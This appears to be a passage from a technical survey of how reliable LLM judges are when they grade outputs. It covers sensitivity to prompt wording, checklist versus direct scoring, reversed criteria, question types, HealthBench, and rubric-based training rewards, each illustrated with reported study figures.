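Without human labels, we can't tell whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that were unreadable. The check meant to show that this didn't matter seems to use data from a side experiment with three judges, because its average swing of 11.5 points is close to that experiment's 11.4, not the main study's 13.4.

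The atomic prompts aren't sub-question scoring, because the judge split the answer, checked the claims and combined the results itself in one call.

### Separating the wording from random noise

A judge can also contradict itself when the prompt stays exactly the same. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, therefore repeated each prompt as well as rewording it. Their measure is:

cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

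Claude Haiku's coherence rating stayed the same for 99.8% of summaries when the prompt was repeated, but for only 79.2% when it was reworded, a change of 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206. The table gives the average change for those of the 25 judges that were consistent enough to measure.

| Task | Possible answers | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes/no | −0.057 |
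| Choose the better of two responses | A/B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A/B | −0.034 |

These are direct and pairwise judgements, not checklists. The second task comes closest to a sub-question, since the judge answers one yes/no question about one short text. The wordings are nearly identical in meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Rewording still changed about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond the judge's own noise, ranging from about 1 in 100 for Gemma 4 31B to 14 in 100 for Magistral Small.

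Much of the instability in the coherence ratings came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as "high" and anything lower as "low", the drop shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. This favours yes/no questions, although a two-level score hides any change from 4 to 5. Reversing the numbering of a scale can also change the scores, and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found no judge that was unaffected.

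A small drop in agreement after the prompt is reworded doesn't always mean that a judge is stable. When Haiku rated summaries in batches of fifty inside an agent program, it repeated only 68.4% of its own ratings. The change in agreement from rewording shrank to −0.124, because Haiku's agreement with itself was already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

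A program checked that each pair of prompts requested the same answers in the same direction, but nobody independently checked that the meanings matched. The missing check matters because an earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn after one prompt accidentally swapped the meanings of yes and no.

Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) ran a smaller test of pairwise judging. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose between two responses to ten questions, 20 times per question with each of two prompts. The majority choice differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Chance might explain one or so of these, since the majority of 20 votes matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, which makes changes more likely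 than in ordinary use.

### What item response theory adds

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a method from exam design that estimates how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Here, the texts take the place of the pupils, and versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that a text gets a rating of at least k is

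P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the text's underlying quality, βₖ is the quality at which the text has an even chance of reaching k, and α measures how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones. If α = 2 and β₄ = 1, a text of quality 1 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text of quality 2 has an 88% chance. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β, but θ stays the same.

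Choi and colleagues compared the original prompt with versions that had typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. For each of the four prompts, they grouped the texts by rating and measured how much θ varied within the groups. They called a judge consistent if the standard deviation of this measure across the prompts was less than 10% of its mean. They also wanted at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences between texts.

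On SummEval, only 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality met both standards. The same judge could do well on one quality and badly on another. For example, GPT-4o-mini's variation was 4% for relevance and 92% for factual consistency.

The consistency measure does not detect a uniform change in strictness, which is roughly what Zhang's third wordings produced. If a typo made the judge add one point to every rating, the same texts would still be grouped together, and the measured variation would be zero.

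More detailed instructions made the ratings steadier on Topical-Chat. For the six judges other than GPT-4o-mini, the variation fell in 22 of 30 cases. Adding chain-of-thought prompting to the detailed instructions raised the variation in 22 of 35 cases and lowered it in 12. Choi and colleagues say that it improved consistency further, but these figures don't support that as a general rule. All of these are direct ratings too.

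### Do checklists make scores steadier?

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, compared direct rating with real sub-question scoring, but they reworded the outputs being judged instead of the judge's prompt. These were travel plans for groups whose members wanted different things. The researchers made 55 versions of each plan with the same content, for example by changing the order in which it discusses the travellers. A good judge should give all 55 the same score.

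Gemini 3 Flash scored the plans from 1 to 10 in several ways. In direct rating, it analysed the plan and stated a score. In a second method, it rated five qualities, and a formula combined the ratings with fixed weights. In the checklist method, it answered yes/no questions, three for each traveller, and a formula converted the weighted share of yeses to the same scale. Gemini always gave the same score to the same input, so all the variation came from the presentation. The table shows the typical spread (the square root of the reported variance) for plans of medium or high quality.

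| Method | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Five rated qualities, fixed weights | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Checklist | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.21 | 1.49 |

Although Zheng and colleagues conclude that structure helps reduce the variation, the checklist scores varied more than direct ratings in three of the four columns. This may be because a borderline yes/no verdict can only change by the full step between 0 and 1, while a rating can move from 6 to 7. The answers to several questions may also depend on the same passage and change together.

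A larger spread would do less harm if the checklist also scored good plans further above mediocre ones. The paper doesn't make that comparison, so the spread doesn't prove that the checklist was worse. A model also did some of the rewriting, so a few versions may have differed in content as well as wording.

The effect of changed verdicts on the score also depends on whether they change in the same direction. Suppose a new wording changes 6% of the verdicts on a 20-question checklist. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go either way, a single output's score typically moves by about 0.05, and the average over 100 outputs hardly moves. If every change is from no to yes, scores rise by 0.06 on average, and scoring more outputs doesn't reduce the shift.

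### Reversing the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the opposite fault with criteria from HealthBench. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a response met a criterion, then judged the same response again after Mistral-7B had rewritten the criterion to mean the opposite. The test covered 1,000 conversations, with responses from Gemma and Llama.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
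|---|---|---|
| One yes and one no | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| No to both | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Yes to both | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Qwen's verdict on a criterion gave almost no information about its verdict on the opposite criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped about as often as it would have by chance. Given how often Qwen's verdict was yes for each version, two unrelated verdicts would have differed about 17% of the time for Gemma and 33% for Llama.

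But some of the double noes may be correct. If the criterion is "gives the correct dose" and the reversed version is "gives a wrong dose", a response that mentions no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues reviewed the reversed criteria by hand, but they don't report how many were strict negations. They also report using a temperature of 1.0 for all model calls and didn't repeat the prompts, so some of the verdicts may be random.

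A second test kept the criterion the same and reversed the output. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Qwen said yes to the first and no to the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and it gave the opposite verdicts in 17.8%. Overall, it said yes to 59% of the satisfying responses and 40% of the violating ones. These rates are s and f in the earlier formula for the expected score, f + (s − f)q, so an output that meets every criterion would score 0.59 on average and one that meets none would score 0.40. Some of Mistral's responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, which would make Qwen look worse than it is.

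Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the criterion, without the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They take this as a sign that the wording of a criterion influences the verdict.

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so their wording can help predict the verdict, just as a teacher can predict which exam questions most pupils will get wrong without reading their answers. HealthBench also has criteria that describe faults, and "no" is usually the right answer to those if most responses don't have the fault. This could explain why words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that got a no. Predicting clinicians' verdicts from the same text would have provided a useful comparison. All 20 averages the paper reports for cross-validation are also identical to those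 for the separate test set, so one set of figures is probably a copying mistake.

### Stronger judges and negated questions

Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so these results are weak evidence about the judges that people would choose now. The judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) responded to changes in meaning much better. When the safety policy in the prompt went from strict to lenient, 32% to 71% of their verdicts changed, nearly always in the right direction. But moving an exception to another place in the policy, which shouldn't matter, also changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. This study also used direct judging, with one verdict on each output.

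Even strong judges can replace a criterion with their own standard. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a judge gave credit for an answer in English because the user had written in English, although that was not the criterion. If a judge isn't using a criterion, reversing it won't change the verdict. The paper gives examples of other errors by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but too few to show how common these errors are.

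*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared affirmative and negated forms of rules for customer-support conversations. The judges agreed less with the reference labels when the rule was negated, and the drop was much larger in Korean than in English. In one case, the judge's written reason described the relevant behaviour correctly, but the judge applied the negated rule backwards and gave the wrong verdict. If two versions of a rule mean the same thing and the verdicts differ, one verdict must be wrong, so comparing the verdicts finds errors without human labels.

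Criteria that describe faults can cause the same confusion. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses several sentences of its prompt to explain that "true" means the fault is present and the response should lose points. For a checklist, it is probably easier to ask "Does the notice make a false claim?" and have the formula count "no" as 1, so that the judge doesn't have to handle the reversal.

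Reversed questions can also reveal whether a judge leans towards one answer. Survey researchers mix them in to detect acquiescence, the tendency to say yes. Judges lean in different directions. PaLI answered yes too often about pictures, and so did GPT-4o and Llama when they answered all the InFoBench questions in one call. Qwen leaned towards no when Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criteria. No standard correction exists, therefore, and it makes sense to ask a sample of questions both ways. Many yeses to both versions of a question suggest a lean towards yes, and many noes to both suggest a lean towards no.

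In theory, asking every question in both normal and reversed form also cancels the lean. If a no to a reversed question counts as 1, the expected score on the reversed questions is (1 − s) + (s − f)q. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the normal questions give scores from 0.20 to 0.95 and the reversed ones from 0.05 to 0.80. The average runs from 0.125 to 0.875, a range that is centered on 0.5 but no wider. This assumes that the judge handles both forms equally well, and the Korean results suggest that it may not.

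### Freezing the checklist and calibrating the score

One remedy is to freeze the checklist, as Jeong did for OpenBioRQ. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combined this with two other steps in a method called RULERS:

1. A model converts a human rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The program saves the result and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text, which the program checks where it can. For each trait, such as organization, the score is the points earned divided by the maximum. Marks of 2, 1, 2 and 2 give 7/8 = 0.875, which the program converts to the trait's scale.
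3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored texts combines the trait scores. A final step adjusts the results so that high and low scores are about as common as they are among people.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with people using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini. Direct rating and CheckEval also went through the calibration in step 3.

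| Texts | Direct rating | CheckEval | RULERS | RULERS without the frozen checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.341 |
| Learners' essays (DREsS) | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| Texts written from data (WebNLG) | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.548 |

RULERS did much better on the essays and slightly better elsewhere. The comparison favours it a little, because its regression could use several trait scores while the other methods had only one final score. Freezing the checklist seems to help on all four datasets, but each difference is less than 1.5 standard errors.

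Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the rubric's criteria and paraphrased them. They report that RULERS' agreement with people stayed fairly stable and that methods with the original rubric in the prompt tended to shift more. They show this only in a chart. Individual texts' scores could have changed even where agreement stayed stable.

Freezing the checklist makes scores comparable, but it also preserves any mistake in the first draft. If the wording makes the judge too strict, every output loses marks. Calibration can correct that, but it needs human scores, and a new set if the task changes substantially.

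### Averaging over wordings and reporting the spread

Without human scores, someone can use several wordings and average the results. Zhang leaves this for future work, but the 12 prompts give an idea of how much it might help. Their average harmful rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. For three wordings chosen at random from a large set with the same spread, the standard deviation of the average would be about 2.5 points. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one wording, but it can't show whether the wordings are too strict on average, and three wordings require three times as many model runs.

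Another remedy is to repeat the same prompt and take the majority answer. In Yagubyan's data, a single vote matched the majority of 50 votes about 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. Repetition reduces random noise but not the effect of the wording, so eleven wordings would probably be more useful than eleven repeats for the same money.

Zhang recommends that benchmarks publish the exact judge prompt and consider reporting results for several wordings. A range such as "between 13% and 38% of answers were harmful" is less satisfying than a single number, but readers can see from it that a five-point difference between two studies may come from their prompts. It takes less work to try a few wordings on a sample and read the outputs whose verdicts change. If most of them involve the same question, as with copyright in HarmBench, that question probably needs a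 clearer criterion.

Sensitivity to wording can also help decide which verdicts a person should check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) combined this sensitivity with two measures of uncertainty to estimate the risk that a panel of judges had chosen the wrong response. The changes to the prompt included swapping the two responses and making the rubric stricter. On LLMBar, the panel was wrong on 37.1% of all pairs but on 23.8% of the half with the lowest estimated risk, compared with 26.5% for the best of four simpler methods. The test used only 83 pairs in each of five runs and concerned pairwise choices, but the same approach could flag checklist verdicts that change with the wording.

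## How reliability depends on the type of question

The answers to Zhang's safety prompts differed most on copyright, where the definition of harm didn't determine the answer. Rewording should matter less when a question has an obvious answer. Here are six types of sub-question, illustrated with the notice about the lift.

| Type | Sample question | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a stated item | Does the notice give a phone number? | Find one thing in the text |
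| Format or count | Is the notice under 60 words? | Count or measure |
| Factual support | Does the manager's request support the day in the notice? | Compare the text with a source |
| Completeness | Does the notice cover everything residents need to know? | Work out what should be there and notice what isn't |
| Absence of a fault | Is the notice free of false claims? | Check every statement |
| Quality or taste | Is the notice friendly? | Apply a standard that the question doesn't state |

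Evaluators can often convert one type of question into another. A completeness question becomes a few presence questions once someone lists what residents need to know, which is roughly how DeCE uses its reference answers. Many format questions, such as those about word count, don't need a judge because a program can answer them exactly.

The type of question is separate from the type of task. A closed task, such as a maths problem with one right answer, can be judged with a question of taste like "Is the proof elegant?" A wedding speech is an open task because it can be good in many ways, but "Does the speech name both spouses?" is a factual question. Furuhashi and colleagues counted the open and closed tasks in their data but didn't test whether the difference affected the judges.

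### A step can be present and still be poor

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked about both presence and quality for the same passages. GPT-5.4 read the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, wrote a legal assessment and predicted the ruling. A proper assessment considers, in four steps, whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) recorded whether each step was present and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive the step was compared with the Court's own reasoning.

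One case concerned printouts sent to prisoners in Türkiye. GPT-5.4 analysed lawfulness thoroughly, but concluded only that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding of unlawfulness before moving to the next step. The Court always decides this point firmly, so the step received a low rating for its vague conclusion, even though it was present.

| | Did the step occur? | How comprehensive is it? | How concise is the whole assessment? |
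|---|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 97% match, kappa 0.14 | alpha 0.09 | alpha 0.11 |
| Judges with students | 96–98% match | ρ 0.16–0.33 | ρ 0.23–0.28 |
| Judges with one another | not reported | alpha 0.41 | alpha 0.08 |

The match of 96% to 98% is weak evidence of reliability, because nearly every step occurred. The published averages imply about 13 noes among the students' 720 answers, so a judge that always said yes would match 98% of them. The students disagreed about 11 of the 240 steps, and each of those steps received at least one no. That leaves about two noes at most, and a unanimous no takes three, so there was probably no step that all three students considered missing. The study therefore can't show whether judges recognize a missing step.

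The low correlations for comprehensiveness don't prove that the judges are bad either. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of (3 × 0.09)/(1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with that average at √0.23 = 0.48. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about 70% of the maximum and Claude's 0.16 is about a third.

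Raina and colleagues describe the students' agreement as strong because 87% of their comprehensiveness ratings were within one point of each other. They attribute the low alphas to ratings bunching at the top of the scale. Bunching does lower alpha, but it also makes agreement within one point more likely by chance, since two people choosing randomly between 4 and 5 would always be that close.

Averages were more reliable than single ratings. All the students and all the judges ranked the three prompts in the same order, and the best assessments came from a prompt in which a legal expert had written out the steps.

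The same material also had a question with one right answer, which was whether GPT-5.4 predicted the ruling correctly. It did in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, while always guessing "violation" would have been right in 77%. Correct predictions had almost no correlation with comprehensive reasoning (0.08), so checking the final answer would have been easy but revealed very little about the reasoning.

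### The same question about different material

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer six yes/no questions about replies by GPT-4o mini. In 300 of the requests, the user wanted advice in a regulated field such as finance, or a decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. The table gives the judges' alpha for the English replies, with raw agreement in parentheses.

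| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Does it consider cultural cues in the request? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

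Judges agreed most about refusals of violent requests, which are easy to recognize. On requests for advice, GPT-4o mini almost never refused, so raw agreement was nearly perfect but alpha was only 0.40.

Agreement on "Is it safe?" had an alpha of 0.60 for violent requests and about zero for requests for financial advice. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard disclaimers, so the judges may have only had to decide whether it refused. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the financial replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, a rule the other judges didn't apply. The question didn't include a policy on financial advice, so the six judges could have disagreed even if they all understood the replies perfectly.

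One word can change a question's type. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the question about warnings in one place as whether the reply gives any warnings, which is a question of presence, and in another as whether it gives enough, which is a question of completeness.

Judges seem particularly weak at noticing omissions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements and found that it often overlooked missing disclaimers, for example when a reply predicted someone's credit score in a single sentence. It called the English version of one reply safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings. They conclude that this judge is better at detecting appropriate content than at noticing what a reply leaves out. That fits Zhang's ASQA results, where judges recognized half-complete answers much better when they split the reference answer into claims.

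The judges were also more consistent about refusals than about explanations when GPT-4o mini reworded the advice. Each judge's self-agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 for refusals and from 0.24 to 0.47 for explanations. But some of the reworded advice was shorter or more cautious, so the correct answers about explanations may have changed too. The study has no human labels, so all these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy.

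### Visible features and unstated standards

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among 21 judges on a much longer list of qualities. For each of 50,013 pairs of responses, the judges chose the better response and decided which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, rigour or warmth. These are comparisons rather than yes/no questions about one text. When two small judges that usually picked the second response were excluded, pairs of judges agreed on 90.7% of attribute comparisons and 77.1% of overall choices.

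Most of that gap arises because the attribute figure includes only the comparisons, about 30% of the total, where both judges gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the responses. The overall choices came from one order and were not filtered. When both used a single order without the filter, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% overall. Only a core set of 20 attributes, selected because judges answered them consistently and often, kept an advantage, at 81.0%. Seven people had a similar gap (92.3% against 62.1%), but the researchers had selected the 23 pairs and the two or three attributes for each.

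The differences between attributes are more useful than the overall gap. These percentages are for the filtered comparisons.

| Attribute | Agreement | Agreement when judges chose different winners | Share of comparisons left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| Use of examples | 95.1 | 94.0 | 35.5 |
| Completeness | 93.5 | 83.8 | 34.9 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.4 | 66.4 | 21.9 |
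| Factual accuracy | 85.2 | 64.3 | 24.8 |
| Readability | 76.0 | 71.2 | 36.7 |
| Original phrasing | 73.8 | 69.1 | 27.7 |

Judges agreed most about features visible on the page, such as length and examples. Questions about accuracy usually have a right answer, but the judge may not know it. The sharp drops in the third column are partly a selection effect. Correctness often decides which response is better, so judges that chose different winners will often have disagreed about correctness.

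Even when two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none, they also chose different winners 14.5% of the time. A fixed formula removes this source of disagreement because it gives every judge's answers the same weights. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's overall choice with a weighted sum of its attribute answers, average agreement with reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. But the researchers had fitted the weights to other labels from the same datasets, so the weights reflected information about the preferred answers that the judges didn't have.

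Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and the three cheaper language models matched human marks more often for a visible feature than for a less visible one in the same rubric. The learners' essays in ELLIPSE are marked from 1 to 5 on six traits. For cohesion, the level descriptions name things a reader can point to, such as transitional words, and the four judges gave the same mark as people for 36% to 45% of essays, compared with 45% agreement between human raters. For grammar, the levels differ mainly in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal", and the same judges matched people on only 0.4% to 19% of essays, compared with 50% between human raters.

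The difference may be because the raters had learned in training how many errors to expect from pupils still learning English, while the judges had only the text. With six traits, though, there could be other reasons. The Decider reached 41% to 43% on grammar with the same descriptions, and its published training data doesn't explain why.

### Questions about pictures

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions about generated pictures by type. GPT-3 writes the questions from a picture's text prompt and assigns each to one of 12 categories, such as object, colour, counting or spatial relation. For "a photo of three dogs", the questions include whether there are three dogs and how many dogs there are, with 1 to 4 as the choices. A second model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers.

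By this measure, the image generator Stable Diffusion did well on colours, materials and animals but badly on shapes, counts and spatial relations. However, a wrong answer can also occur when the model answering the questions misreads a good picture. To distinguish misreadings from bad pictures, Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the questions. The best answering model matched people 84.5% of the time, and under a quarter of its wrong answers were misreadings. People agreed with one another much more on these narrow questions (alpha 0.88) than when they rated how well a picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5 (0.67), although the two samples of pictures differed.

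Cho and colleagues went further and measured the answering model's accuracy for each type of question. The table shows how often PaLI matched people.

| Question about | Match with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Colour | 83.6 |
| Presence of a whole object | 82.6 |
| Spatial relation | 78.3 |
| Count | 67.4 |
| Material | 59.1 |
| Shape | 53.9 |
| Style | 21.1 |
| Written text | 13.7 |

This comes closer to a direct test of question types than the text studies do, but the percentages describe a 2023 model. The model did better on questions about presence than on counting, and very badly on questions about style. PaLI's lowest score, 13.7%, was on whether a sign says what the prompt asked for. That question has a settled answer that anyone who can read can check, so the low score reflects a weakness of the model.

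Cho and colleagues attribute the low figure for style to subjectivity and a lack of expertise. People disagree about whether a painting is "highly detailed", and many don't know what a Studio Ghibli picture should look like. But this can't fully explain the figure, because random guessing would match people's answers about 40% of the time, according to Cho and colleagues. PaLI matched them only 21% of the time, so PaLI and the people tended toward different answers.

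Later studies disagree about how much narrow questions help with pictures. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) found that neither TIFA nor the method of Cho and colleagues did significantly better than CLIPScore, an older measure of overall similarity between picture and text. This was especially true of difficult errors that image generators had made naturally. *GenEval 2*, a benchmark from December 2025, returns to narrow questions with Soft-TIFA, which combines judgements about the basic elements of a picture. The paper's abstract reports closer agreement with people and argues that methods that judge the whole picture are more likely to drift from human opinion over time.

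### Forcing a graded quality into yes or no

Friendliness is a matter of degree, so a judge answering a yes/no question about it has to choose a cutoff. Suppose the friendliness of lift notices is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two judges perceive it identically, but one says yes above 0.4 and the other above 0.6. They disagree on a fifth of the notices, and their kappa is only 0.62, though they would rank all the notices in the same order. If every notice were between 0.4 and 0.6, they would disagree every time.

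Asking several questions with different cut-offs recovers some of the scale. For example, a checklist could ask whether the notice is at all friendly, whether most of it is friendly and whether all of it is. A friendlier notice then gets more yeses. But all three answers depend on the same impression, and the judge still has to decide what counts as friendly.

Sub-questions often work better when they are about something a reader can point to. For the prison case, "Is the analysis of lawfulness good?" could become "Does it reach a firm conclusion on lawfulness?" Judges would probably agree more on the second question, but it covers less, since a firm conclusion can be wrong.

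When a long output is only partly good, rating each part separately can also reveal disagreements that an overall rating would hide. In the study by Raina and colleagues, the judges rated the step on legitimate aims lowest for two of the three prompts, while the students found the step on necessity weakest for all three.

For factual answers, the judge in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) can choose from four verdicts: the answer meets a requirement, partially meets it, doesn't address it, or contradicts it in a way that would mislead the reader. "Partially meets" is for answers that are roughly right but too vague. A plain no would not distinguish an omission from a misleading contradiction. For example, a lift notice with the wrong phone number is worse than one with no number, because residents would call a stranger.

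### A weak judge or an unsettled question

When a judge disagrees with people, it helps to first check whether the people agree with one another. *GenEval* (2023) used an object detector instead of a language model to check pictures, and the detector's agreement with people rose to 91% on pictures where all the annotators agreed. So some of the detector's apparent errors were on pictures that the annotators disagreed about.

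The factuality marks that Rao and Callison-Burch studied show the opposite pattern. Jev matched the human mark on 46% of the answers that divided the raters, but on only 17% of the 23 answers on which they were unanimous. Random disagreement among people can't explain that. In two of the divided cases, the people were probably wrong. Two of the three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it said that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes, which in most sets only light an LCD screen from behind. They gave the same mark to an answer that said SD cards don't need a power supply. All the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared on these answers marked them down, and the language models identified the false claims.

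People may also apply a standard that the question leaves out. Model judges were asked the same question about how engaging replies were in two collections of conversations. Their scores were close to the human raters' on average for Topical-Chat, but about one level lower on a three-level scale for PersonaChat. Raising all the judges' PersonaChat scores by one level increased their agreement with the human raters from at most 27% to at least 70%. The human raters gave the top level in 59% of their PersonaChat ratings and 35% of their Topical-Chat ratings, so the PersonaChat raters may have judged each reply against others in the collection.

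Sometimes a question doesn't apply. One Topical-Chat criterion is whether a reply uses a given fact well, but in 18 of the sampled cases no fact was given. The raters answered yes every time, while the three language models each answered no in 12 or 13 cases. Neither answer makes much sense, and "not applicable" would have been better.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving untrained readers the same text that the judges get. If those readers also mark lower than the trained raters, the text is probably missing part of the standard, and adding graded examples may help. If they match the trained raters, the problem is more likely with the judges.

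## Use in benchmarks and as a training reward

Errors in a checklist matter more once developers publish scores based on it or train models to raise those scores. HealthBench has been used in both ways. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. The tested model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations with lay users and health professionals. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly, apply to many.

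GPT-4.1 judges each criterion in a separate call, and the score is the points earned minus any penalties, divided by the positive points available. If 20 points are available and a false reassurance carries a penalty of 8, a reply that earns 16 points but includes the false reassurance scores (16 − 8)/20 = 0.40, and a reply with only the false reassurance scores −0.40. HealthBench averages the scores over all the conversations before raising a negative result to zero, so one harmful reply can still lower a model's total.

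Arora and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 replies and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which uses HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check on 3,000 of the replies and got 0.707. If yes and no verdicts were equally common, a judge that is right 71% of the time would score roughly the same. Even a perfect judge couldn't reach 1.0, because physicians sometimes disagree with each other.

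The check of GPT-4.1 against physicians covers only the consensus criteria. In the AI Overviews study, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, so most of the score came from a kind of criterion on which nobody had checked the model this way. Other judges may also be less reliable than GPT-4.1, like the small one that Bagaria and colleagues tested with reversed criteria.

### Harder versions and longer answers

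HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were difficult for leading models. HealthBench Professional, from 2026, has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. In about a third of them, the physician was trying to make the assistant fail. The table shows some results from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Korean company NAVER. All the models reasoned before answering.

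| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.8 | 42.0 |
| KMed-31B (Gemma 4 31B after medical training) | 51.5 | 59.2 |

These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's published figures, because the KMed team used GPT-5 mini as the judge, while OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. The KMed team's figures are also not adjusted for length. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional defines a second score that penalizes length. Applying that adjustment changes the order of the models on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B's lead is therefore weak evidence that it gives the best medical advice, especially because its training rewarded meeting similar criteria.

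### Turning the score into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Most of these studies use GRPO, which compares each reply's score with the average for that prompt. If four replies score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.55, so training raises the probability of the last reply and lowers that of the other three. A criterion that all four replies meet has no effect, and neither does a judge's tendency to score them all too high by the same amount. But if the judge favors one style of reply, the model will learn that style.

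Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. GPT-4o and o3-mini used a reference answer to write a list of criteria for each prompt, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o mini then judged the replies in one of two ways. In the first, it gave a verdict on each criterion, and a formula computed the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In the second, it read the whole list and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which is direct rating with a rubric in the prompt.

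The single rating worked best overall. Compared with a rating made without criteria, it raised the trained model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums are easier to interpret but may be brittle.

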